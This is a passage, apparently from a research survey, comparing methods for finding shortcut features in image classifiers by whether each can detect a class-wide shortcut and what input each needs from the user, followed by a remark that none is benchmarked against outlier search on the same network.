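| Method | Could it find a shortcut in every sample of a class? | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis | Only if another class shares it | Distances in meaning between classes |
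| SemanticLens | Yes, if the neurons' example pictures show it | Lists of valid and spurious concepts, and a person to inspect the rest |
| WASP | Probably, if there is a word for it | Class names and a list of possible concepts |
| Principal components for each class | Not if it contributes equally to every picture | A person to judge the components |
| CLIP's singular vectors | Probably, if there is a word for it | A guess about the kind of feature that is spurious |
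| SPELUNKA | No | A query and a collection of matching pictures |
| UNMASK | Not if the cue appears only in that class | Training examples and the trained model |
| Deephys | Yes, if the second dataset breaks the link | A second labelled dataset and a person to inspect the neurons |

Only the work on CLIP's singular vectors requires naming the kind of shortcut in advance. SemanticLens works better with good guesses, but inspecting the unexpected neurons can reveal shortcuts that the lists miss.

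None of these papers compares its method with an outlier search on the same network in its main experiments. Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis comes closest. It uses DORA's distance and found several of the same watermark classes, but it searched output neurons for similar pairs instead of hidden neurons for outliers. It is therefore unknown which approach would find more shortcuts for the same amount of inspection.
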